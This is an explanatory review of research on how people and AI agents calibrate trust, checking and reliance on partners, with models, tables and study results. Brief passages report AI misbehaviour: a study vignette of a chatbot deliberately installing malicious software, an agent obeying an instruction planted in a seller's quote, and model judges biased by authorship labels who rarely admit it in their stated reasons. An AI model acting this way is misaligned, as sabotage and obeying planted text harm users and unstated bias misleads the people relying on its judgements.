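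Participants saw the group's total but not how much each member had given. Their contributions depended mainly on how much they and their group had given in the previous round. The researchers estimated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. They had not planned this test in advance, and the participants came from only about 80 groups.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that totals obscure each player's conduct, so players can't connect the label to how the AI behaves. A simpler reason may also be that a player who wanted to give less to the AI would have had to give less to two other people as well. In the bargaining game, by contrast, players could make a separate offer to each opponent. Buying a laptop is more like the bargaining game, because the buyer deals only with the seller's agent.

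### Whether one AI's failure counts against the others

If people judge AI systems as a group, separately from humans, one system's bad conduct should lower their opinion of the rest. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in government, in areas such as welfare benefits and law enforcement. People generalised an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. For example, if a program wrongly refuses somebody a benefit, people's opinion of other programs falls more than their opinion of other officials would after an official's mistake.

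Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, looked for the same pattern in moral judgements. Participants read a short story about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts everyone's work before a deadline. In the other, it installs ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely assistants of that kind were to do them.

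In the first study, with 720 people, the bad act affected ratings of the whole group for both chatbot and human assistants. The rating for chatbot assistants in general was 2.7 after the ordinary story and 3.9 after the bad one. For human assistants, it was 2.7 and 3.5. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

The second study, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about much larger groups. The rating for AIs in general was 2.5 after the ordinary story and 3.6 after the bad one. The rating for humans in general barely differed, at 4.1 and 4.2. The double standard in the paper's title is that one bad assistant damaged the standing of all AIs but not of all humans.

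However, even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They had started with a low opinion of humanity, and one more story did little to lower it. People also base their view of humans on a lifetime of cases, while most have met few AI systems. If someone averages the cases they know, a fifth case moves the average by a fifth of the difference between the new case and the old average, while a hundredth case moves it by only a hundredth of that difference. Opinions of AIs may therefore have changed more partly because people have less experience with them, and the gap might shrink as people deal with more agents. Manoli and colleagues prefer the explanation that people see AI systems as more similar to one another than humans are, which Longoni and colleagues also support.

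Both explanations are plausible, but Manoli and colleagues did not test the mechanism. They also measured opinions about a fictional assistant, and those opinions may not match what people do when their own money is at stake. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to use another AI system afterwards.

Holding one system's failure against another may be reasonable. Agents that run on the same model can share a flaw, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. A buyer whose shopping agent obeyed an instruction planted in a seller's quote has good reason to worry about other agents on that model. The buyer has much less reason to worry about other agents if the loss came from one retailer ordering its agent to promise laptops that were out of stock. In Lee and See's terms, distrusting AI systems in general would then lack specificity,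 because the retailer was responsible.

### Labels more precise than "AI"

The labels in these games and stories distinguished AI from humans, not Claude from GPT, so they give evidence about trust in AI as a category and only indirect evidence about trust in a provider. Even a study that names products may treat them as interchangeable. In *A race to belief* (2025), 102 students in Colombia read 30 situations in which they might want guidance and used a slider to show how strongly they preferred an AI agent or a human adviser. The AI agent could be ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, but the scale did not compare these products with each other. The AI agent also always appeared on the left, so a habit of favouring one side of the screen could look like a preference for one kind of adviser.

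More detailed labels can also bring in associations unrelated to conduct. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled by gender and as human or AI. The gender given to an AI partner affected how people cooperated with it. A company's name could have a similar effect, for instance if people associate it with a country they dislike. To measure this, an experimenter would have to show people the same answer or offer under different companies' names, so that any difference in trust would come from the name.

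For a buyer who learns from experience, the benefit of a more precise label is easier to calculate. Suppose one agent turns out to have a security flaw that every agent on the same model shares, and that 10% of agents on other models have it too. If the buyer knows only that the next agent is an AI, and there is a 30% chance that it runs on the same model, the chance that it has the flaw is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

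If a reliable label shows that the next agent runs on a different model, the chance that it has the flaw falls to 10%, whereas if the label shows the same model, the chance is 100%. The buyer with the vague label has to be moderately suspicious of every agent, and will turn away some safe ones and accept some unsafe ones. But the better label helps only if it is true, and a seller whose model has the flaw would have a reason to name a different one.

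## How much checking does a partner deserve?

A buyer who can't rely on a partner's label can check the work instead. But every check takes time or money, and some partners make so few mistakes that checking their work is wasteful.

Suppose the shopping agent regularly pays another agent to compare the specifications of laptops. A wrong comparison costs the owner $20. The shopping agent can check a comparison for $1, and the check catches every error. The other agent's operator advertises a model that gets 3% of comparisons wrong, but there is a 10% chance that it has substituted a cheaper model that gets 30% wrong. The chance of an error is then

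0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.057

so an unchecked comparison loses $1.14 on average. That is more than the price of a check, so the shopping agent should check every comparison.

If the operator's attestation of the model cuts the chance of a substitute to 1%, the chance of an error falls to 0.0327 and the average loss to $0.654. The shopping agent should then stop checking. Its cost per comparison drops from $1 to $0.654, so the attestation is worth up to $0.346 per comparison.

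This calculation assumes that the buyer knows both error rates, can correct any error it finds for free, and can afford to lose $20 now and then. It also assumes that the operator does not become careless when the checks stop. The $0.346 saving applies to operators who pass the attestation. If operators with substitutes stay in the market and fail it, the buyer still has to check their work, and the average saving falls to about $0.31. The attestation saves nothing once an error costs more than about $31, because the buyer should check even an attested partner.

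### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if the chance of an error is greater than the cost of the check divided by the cost of the error. In the example, this threshold is 1/20, or 5%. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's version of this rule for factories that buy parts. In one of his examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit it bought. Repairing a television with a faulty circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty, and only 15 in 100,000 were. Each television contained 60 circuits, so the company wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so even one mistake in 1,000 transactions justified checking them all.

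The rule recommends checking everything or nothing because it treats all items as equally likely to be faulty. Even "nothing" includes occasional inspections to check that the supplier's process remains stable. Emmanuel Papadakis, who applied the rule to cases from manufacturing, calls this stability a critical assumption. In several of his cases, full inspection had to continue for a long period because the process did not improve enough.

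An agent's operator can suddenly make this assumption false by installing another model. Suppose the shopping agent checks one comparison in ten, and the operator switches to the model that errs 30% of the time. The shopping agent will catch the first error after 33 comparisons on average, and by then it will have accepted about nine wrong comparisons.

A check of the partner's work also does nothing about the buyer's own mistakes. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of agents in which each can inherit an error or make a new one. The benefit of a check is

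*λ*(1 − *g*)*μρ*

where *λ* is the cost of an error in the final result, *g* is the chance that the agent spoils the job itself, *μ* is the chance that it receives bad input, and *ρ* is the share of bad input that the check removes. With the numbers from the laptop example and *g* = 0, the benefit is $1.14. If the shopping agent would choose the wrong laptop 15% of the time even with a correct comparison, the benefit falls to $0.97, and the $1 check no longer pays.

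A check is also less useful if the checker tends to make the same errors as the agents it checks. The models that Kim and colleagues studied tended to share errors in this way. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers nine agents that vote on an answer. In one version, each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but a shared problem raises this to 90% in one case out of ten. These assumptions imply that the majority is wrong about 12% of the time. A checker that errs in 2% of cases, whether or not the shared problem occurs, would reduce this to 2%. If the shared problem always misleads the checker too, the error rate stays at about 12% even when every answer is checked.

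### How agents treated a reliable teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses a game to measure whether AI agents check a partner less as its record improves. Four agents must find a four-part password. Each receives a simple arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part. For the other parts, an agent sees only who has endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

Each agent starts with four coins. In every round it can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password made from the endorsed answers. If the password is correct, all surviving agents escape and keep their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer leaves the game with nothing. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

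Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it right or wrong on a set schedule. The others never saw directly that D was wrong, but could infer it if someone who checked D's puzzle got a different answer or a volunteer's password failed.

Some models are more cautious than others even with a stranger, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games. The ordinary version carried a running summary from game to game. The study covered six snapshots (dated releases of a model), two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It included at least 50 games per model without memory, five runs with a D that was always right, and ten runs of 11 games for each schedule of failures. The table shows the total checks per game by the three tested agents in games where D was right.

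| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Change | Checks after D failed in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after the failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
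| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen reports its reduction as statistically significant in the main table but as nonsignificant in the appendix.

Most of the checks that disappeared had been on agents other than D. GPT-5.1 initially aimed only 7% of its checks at D, or about 0.2 per game, so nearly all the checks it gave up were on copies of itself. The reduction therefore reflects the whole team's success. One Opus agent said it decided to stop checking because earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

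### What changed after a failure

When D failed in the first game, it had not yet built a good record. Over the next ten games, in which D was reliable, GPT-5.1 and the two Claude models still checked less than their versions without memory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its version without memory. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. The Claude models did not, and Chen describes them as rechecking the whole team.

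That description fits Opus better than Sonnet, whose total after this failure was practically the same as when D was always right. The evidence for Sonnet is clearer in games where D was right three times and then wrong twice. Sonnet made 2.87 checks per game there, compared with 2.20 when D was always right, and Opus made 2.51, compared with 1.33. Rechecking everyone can be sensible, since a failed password doesn't reveal which part was wrong.

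Chen also varied the timing of two failures by D, which was wrong either in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after the consecutive failures and 24% after the separated ones. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that two failures in a row create a narrative in the agents' memory that D is unreliable, while separated failures rarely do.

But the number of checks barely differed. Sonnet made 2.13 per game after clustered failures and 2.11 after spread ones, and Opus made 2.23 and 2.27. Clustering therefore changed whom these models checked much more than how often they checked. Chen gives the full averages only for the two Claude models. Part of the difference comes from the schedules, because the average for spread failures includes games 2 to 4, when D had failed only once. It may also be reasonable to take consecutive failures more seriously,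 since they could mean an operator installed a bad update.

When D had a good record before its two failures, some models aimed fewer of their checks at it and others aimed more. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the failures came after three good games, and 55% if they came at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead aimed a larger share at D when the failures came after the good games (92% versus 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% versus 21% for Gemini).

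### What the checks cost the team

GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in all six conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. The order of the others depended on how D behaved. When D was reliable, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per agent per game, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 3.80, while Sonnet earned 3.08. When D failed in the first two games, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 1.92 and Sonnet only to 2.71.

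Chen associates stronger trust with higher earnings, but GPT-5.4-mini earned 3.44 coins with a reliable partner, more than either Claude model, even though it reduced its checking only slightly. Its earnings were high because it spent few coins. It had checked little from the start, so it did not have to learn to trust its partner to save them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more by failing to act than by paying for checks. In the conditions where D sometimes failed, it made 5.6 checks per game, or just under two per agent. If all its agents had survived, they would have kept about two coins each. Only 44% survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, so its average earnings were about 0.9 coins. Almost all of its eliminations (99%) happened because nobody volunteered in a round.

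This result depends partly on the game's rules, which penalize every round of delay. If waiting carried no penalty and a wrong password eliminated the whole team, an agent that checks heavily might do better than the others. Chen also did not test whether Flash would act sooner if it were made to check less, so its excessive checking and indecision may have a common cause.

Chen acknowledges that the samples are small, the puzzles are easy and D cannot adapt to how the others treat it. The findings apply to six dated releases in one game and do not rank the providers.

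The study does not calculate how much checking would have been best. An agent that has four coins and doubts only D's answer keeps three coins if it checks and escapes. If it does not check, it keeps four when D is right and none when D is wrong. As a rough estimate that ignores the danger of spending another round, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that D is wrong exceeds one in four. Without a proper calculation for every situation in the game, the study can show how much each model changed its checking, but not whether it changed by the right amount.

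### Tasks with a known best choice

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios for which a computer can work out the best choice at every point. Each scenario has three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it or use a backup. The instructions state every cost and probability. The total cost to expect from an action is

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = *E*[*c* | *h*, *a*] + Σ *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) *V*(*h*, *a*, *o*)

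Here *h* is the information available so far, *a* is the action and *c* is the immediate cost. *V* is the lowest expected cost of the remaining stages after a piece of feedback *o*, and the sum weights it by the probability of each possible *o*. The best action has the lowest *Q*.

In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at, and 30% of the time otherwise. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, in order, and a guaranteed backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change replaces the partner's ability at X with a new one, which is equally likely to be good or bad.

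If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%, but the software change lowers it to 72.5%. Delegating the last job then has an expected loss of 3.18, which is less than the backup fee of 3.5, so the model should delegate it. If the first job fails, the expected loss from delegating is 5.88, so the model should use the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect this choice. A buyer could use the same calculation after an operator updates its agent.

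Chu and Huang tested seven models. The table gives the share of scenarios in which all three decisions were among the best available, followed by results from three smaller groups of scenarios.

| Model | All three decisions best | Unneeded tests, of 32 | Of these, worthless before the fee | Useful tests skipped, of 42 | Chose to learn when it paid, of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | – | 0 | 15 |
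| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The first column somewhat understates the judgement of DeepSeek and Qwen. An answer that the scoring software could not read counted as an error and ended the scenario, so DeepSeek never reached 82 of its 972 decisions and Qwen never reached 98.

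Many of the wrong choices were also only slightly worse than the best action. On a scale where the best action at each decision scores 0 and the worst scores 100, Sol averaged 0.2, DeepSeek 1.2 and Haiku 8.0.

### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is how much it reduces a decision-maker's expected loss, before subtracting the resources used to get it. A test is worth something only if at least one of its possible results would lead to a different and better decision.

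In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a team working with an archive can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it. The expected cost of the whole scenario is 10.009 without the test. Testing lowers it to 9.962, but the fee brings the total to 10.262. The information is worth about 0.046, less than a sixth of its price. Every model except Sol bought the test.

This scenario belongs to a group of 74 in which a model can first test one of two partners, knowing that one of them may later be replaced. In 32 of them, testing was not worth its fee, but the seven models together ran 108 tests in those scenarios anyway. Of these tests, 61 had no value even before the fee, because the best next step would have been the same whatever they showed. In all but one of the 108 cases, the model tested the partner that was going to stay. This may be because a result about that partner remains relevant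 for longer.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that an imperfect check can lose its value when the stakes are very high as well as when they are low. The paper considers an agent deciding whether to act on a memory that may be false, but the same reasoning applies to a partner's work if the buyer can only accept it or walk away. Suppose the chance of an error is 5.7%, walking away costs $5, and a check catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of an error is still about 0.6%. If an error would cost less than $5, the buyer should accept the work even when the check finds one. If an error would cost more than about $830, the buyer should walk away even after a clean result. The check can affect the decision only between these two amounts, and even there it has to be worth its fee.

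A model can also gain information from ordinary work. In 15 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed something that improved later decisions. In one, two advisers each recommended a route. Reserving both routes had an immediate expected cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But a model that reserved both would learn only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

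Claude Sonnet 5 chose the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Seven of them had a matching version in which the model could buy similar information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet made the best choice in all seven of those versions. It bought too many tests in one group of scenarios and missed useful information in another, so counting its tests would not have revealed both problems.

### Changing in the right direction, by the wrong amount

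Chu and Huang also compared 36 pairs of histories to see whether a model responds to evidence at all. The difference between the histories should change the decision in 31 pairs and should not in the other five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all changed their decisions in exactly those 31 pairs. But both decisions in a pair were the best ones in only 35 pairs for Gemini, 31 for Claude and 34 for DeepSeek.

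In one pair, the model chooses a contract. It should keep the basic contract if the partner's last job passed inspection, and pay for one that rewards good performance if the job failed. Gemini and Sonnet bought the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. They were right to be more cautious after the failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases.

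An experimenter who looked only for a reaction would have counted this as success. Similarly, a model in Chen's game that doubles its checks after a failure has reacted to D's record, but doubling may be too much or too little. The right amount of reliance also depends on how much effort a check takes, how much harm an error would do and how long the evidence will stay relevant.

Other evidence suggests that models can often judge a partner's reliability from its record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to identify the most reliable of four peers from past interactions. Most did so more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On a harder set, two small Qwen models succeeded only 40% to 52.5% of the time, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

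Chu and Huang tested whether correct beliefs lead to good choices by giving the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence in 24 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Knowing the right probabilities was not enough for these models to choose well. Models may still misjudge the evidence in longer relationships. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount early on but too little later.

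Chu and Huang's scenarios have only three stages, so they provide little evidence about longer relationships. Each model attempted each scenario once, and another attempt might have gone differently. The models also had no tools, so some errors may come from poor arithmetic rather than poor judgement about partners. The benchmark gave the shopping agent its partner's true error rates. In practice, the agent would have to estimate them, which could make good choices harder.

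Software could do the calculation for the agent. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the benefit of asking a user a question and weigh it against the burden of answering. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and online shopping, this matched or beat rules that the researchers had tuned by hand. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) combined an unreliable check that uses few resources with a reliable one that uses many. Their best policy accepts work that scores high on the first check, rejects work that scores low, and uses the second check only for scores in between. On mathematical problems and sequences of decisions, it was about as reliable as using the second check every time and used far fewer resources.

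### When more checking is safer

Chen concludes from the game that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. One model in one game is thin evidence, but the objection does not depend on it. If an agent has to stop an attack on a computer network, for example, the damage may grow while the agent checks a colleague's warning for the third time. Requiring constant checking can also make the checks worse. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people who worked with AI agents checked less carefully in the second half of a session, partly because they were tired and in a hurry.

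Still, more checking is often safer when failures are rare but severe. If a failure would cost $10,000 and a check costs $1, checking pays whenever the failure rate is above one in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 flawless jobs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. After 200 flawless jobs, it could still be as high as 1.5% at the same confidence level. An agent that stops checking after ten good games, as some did in Chen's experiment, would be taking a large risk with these stakes.

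The break-even rule is too permissive for some buyers. It compares average costs, which suits a company that can absorb an occasional loss. A small shop that would go bankrupt after one failure cannot recover by saving $1 on each of the next thousand checks, so it has reason to keep checking even when checks cost more than they save on average.

People underestimate the benefit of checking when failures are hidden, because they see the bill for unneeded checks but not the errors they missed. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose conflicts of interest within three business days. If the firm wrongly assumes that a simple program can detect every breach, all its agents may repeat the same violation without anyone noticing. Each unnecessary review by a more capable model wastes only the price of one call.

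When errors are hard to see, a buyer who stops checking a partner's work also stops learning how reliable the partner is. In Chen's game, a wrong password had an immediate and visible effect. An error in a market report may never be noticed, so a long period without complaints could mean that the reports are good or that nobody has checked them. Checking a random one in ten comparisons would cost the shopping agent only $0.10 per comparison and would keep its record of the partner up to date. If the partner cannot predict which jobs will be checked, it cannot limit its bad work to the unchecked ones.

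## Should agents be told which model their partner is?

An accurate label naming its partner's model can help an agent avoid a model with a known flaw, and a log of which model did what helps investigators after a purchase goes wrong. But anything in an agent's prompt can influence its decisions, even when it is irrelevant to them. If the word "Qwen" in a prompt makes an agent less cooperative no matter how its partner behaves, even an accurate label can do harm. People who favour disclosure therefore have to show that agents use labels well and that telling only the operator isn't enough.

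### Groups that split along their labels

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put agents in groups of 9, 12 or 25 and varied only what the agents knew about one another's models. The models came from up to five open-weight families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM.

The agents played two games. In Leader Election, every agent voted for a leader in each round, and the group succeeded if one candidate received at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents voted to remove one member at a time until only a few remained, and each removal required about two-thirds of the votes. With each vote, an agent sent its choice and a short message to two others it had picked. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

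To look for factions, the researchers recorded how often an agent that received another's vote cast the same vote in the next round. A program used these matches to sort the agents into clusters. The researchers then scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, from about zero (no relation) to one (a perfect match). They counted a result as factional only if agents also agreed more within labels than between them and the result passed four statistical tests. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes and mixtures of families, with 50 runs for each configuration.

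| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

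Factions formed in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names, and in none of the 12 without labels.

When the names were shuffled, the clusters mostly followed the false names, which suggests that names influenced the agents more than writing style did. Models from one family tend to write alike, so with true labels, agents that cluster because they find a familiar style convincing would look the same as agents that cluster by name. With shuffled labels, two agents that run on Qwen might be named Gemma and GPT-OSS. If style caused the clusters, those two agents would still tend to end up together.

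In groups of nine with four, three and two agents per family, the clusters also partly matched the true families, but this follows from how the labels had to be distributed. Four of the five agents outside the largest family had to carry its name, so all the agents in at least one of the two smaller families shared that false name. A cluster based on that name therefore also contained a whole true family.

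Colour labels such as teal and coral divided the agents as well as model names did, and in Exclusion they often divided them more sharply. The agents therefore didn't need an opinion about Qwen or Gemma to form factions.

Del Giudice and colleagues also calculated the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages and votes. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their own family regardless of how the peers were labeled, but their tendency to repeat a peer's vote depended on the labels.

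### What the factions cost

On average, groups with true labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens than groups without labels, and their success rate was 81% instead of 96%. The success rates leave out the 25-agent version of Exclusion, in which only 8 of 100 unlabelled runs and no labelled runs succeeded. The largest measured drop was in Exclusion with 12 agents, where labels lowered the success rate by 39%.

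The labels may have had nothing to offer in these games because any leader would do. A third task partly addresses this concern. Groups discussed difficult science questions from a test called GPQA-Diamond and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's answer. Labels could help here if some model families are better at science. Groups with true labels were still about 10% less likely to succeed and took 15 to 31% more rounds. But the agents saw only the names, not how accurate each family was on such questions. With that information, they might have chosen better leaders.

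The agents also learned their own label, which gave them a group to belong to, so the experiments can't show whether an agent that knows only its partner's model would behave the same way. The experiments also used fairly small open models in text-only games, and Del Giudice and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude.

The proposed remedy is to hide the model labels from the agents and show them only to the orchestrator, the program that assigns work to the agents. The agents would learn only what matters for the task, such as which peer can search a database. The orchestrator could still send a job to the most suitable model, and an auditor could trace an error to the model that made it.

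### When a similar partner is a reason to cooperate

Knowing that a partner is similar can also help two agents avoid a bad outcome. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score from 0 to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. Without mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time.

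As the score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of games when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero. GPT-4o cooperated in some games and defected in others at every score. Each model played only ten games at each score, so Claude's peak represents seven games.

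A simple example shows why an agent might cooperate with a similar partner. Suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. If the partner's choice has no connection with the agent's own, defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. But a partner that reasons in exactly the same way will make the same choice, so cooperating is better because each player earns 2 instead of 1.

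The same reasoning works for partners that are only partly alike. Let *p* be the chance that the partner makes the same choice for the same reasons, and suppose that it otherwise defects. The expected earnings are

cooperate: 2*p*

defect: 1

so cooperating is better when *p* is above one-half. Kundu and colleagues' formal model gives the same threshold for their version of the game. In a few cases, models instead assumed that a partner who didn't match them would do the opposite. Defecting would then earn *p* + 3(1 − *p*), and cooperating would pay only when *p* is above three-quarters.

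Philosophers disagree about this argument. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do, and so supports cooperation. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. It recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, which explains why even a score of 100% did not change its choice.

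Both kinds of reasoning are selfish. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons players wrote down. Maximising the player's own earnings was important at every score, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Arguments that a similar partner would choose alike became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the written reasoning.

### Scores from dice and coins

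A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it helps predict what the partner will do in the game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models accounted for this by telling five of them how the score had supposedly been produced. In some versions, it measured agreement on moral dilemmas, a personality test or expert-level questions. In two others, it came from die rolls or coin tosses, which are unrelated to the partner's decisions.

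Gemini and Claude still responded to the random scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated them as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Otherwise, the source of the score made little difference. In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after reading only that a score existed but was unavailable.

This makes the signal easy to abuse. In the example above, a buyer who believes that *p* is 95% expects to earn 1.9 by cooperating. If the seller has invented the score and defects, the buyer earns nothing and the seller earns 3. The shopping agent could similarly lose its deposit if a seller's agent claimed to run on the same model and reason the same way. An attestation could confirm the model, but the two agents would still have opposite instructions about the price.

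Models can't easily avoid this by judging similarity for themselves. When Kundu and colleagues showed models one another's answers and reasoning, the models rated each other as highly similar, even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. So an agent that explains a decision in familiar terms might seem more similar to its partner than it is.

### The same work under a different label

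Labels also affect the checks a buyer might rely on. Earlier research found that models used as judges often favour their own outputs. This may be a bias, or those outputs may be better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections on four qualities, from 1 to 7. The selections contained no new text, so a judge could not recognise its own writing style. Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average than those of other models. However, some models' selections also received high ratings from nearly every other judge. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the models' average preference for their own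 selections was 0.003 points, which is practically nothing.

That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. With those judges included, the preference was 0.18 points. But an analysis of all ten judges that let the preference vary by judge found no significant preference overall.

Chae and colleagues then took pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally and labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's. The average rating was 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had actually made the selection. All ten judges gave higher ratings to work labeled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro raised their ratings for work with that label, GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings for work labeled as another model's, and six models did both.

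A smaller experiment with research proposals gave a similar result. The label "your own" raised the judges' overall ratings by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility ratings by 0.1.

A buyer can avoid this effect by not telling the judge which model did the work. But that doesn't reduce the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found. To find a judge with different weaknesses, somebody has to know which model did the work.

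### Human authors, experts and other models

Model judges also respond to whether a text is labelled as written by a person. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models identical information under different labels. Both trusted it more when it was labelled as human-written than as AI-written. An analysis of the models' internal processing found that they gave more attention to the label than to the content. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, 2025), people trusted health information written by a language model more than information written by people, but trusted text with a human label more than text with an AI label.

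The bias was larger in models than in people when they judged literary style. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested 13 models and found that it persisted even when the label described the author as an award-winning AI. By contrast, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of logical fallacies more than models' judgements. One possible reason is that a fallacy can be found in the argument itself, so the label has less influence.

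An agent's owner may not notice this bias from the agent's explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that model judges most preferred work labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's, but rarely mentioned the label in their reasons. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 18 percentage points.

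Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models defer more to people than to other models. They asked four models 900 yes-or-no questions about short texts, general facts that required several steps of reasoning, and moral judgements. In one experiment, each question came with the unanimous answer of a group of experts, friends or other language models, and that answer was right half the time for every group. In another experiment, a person and a language model gave opposite answers.

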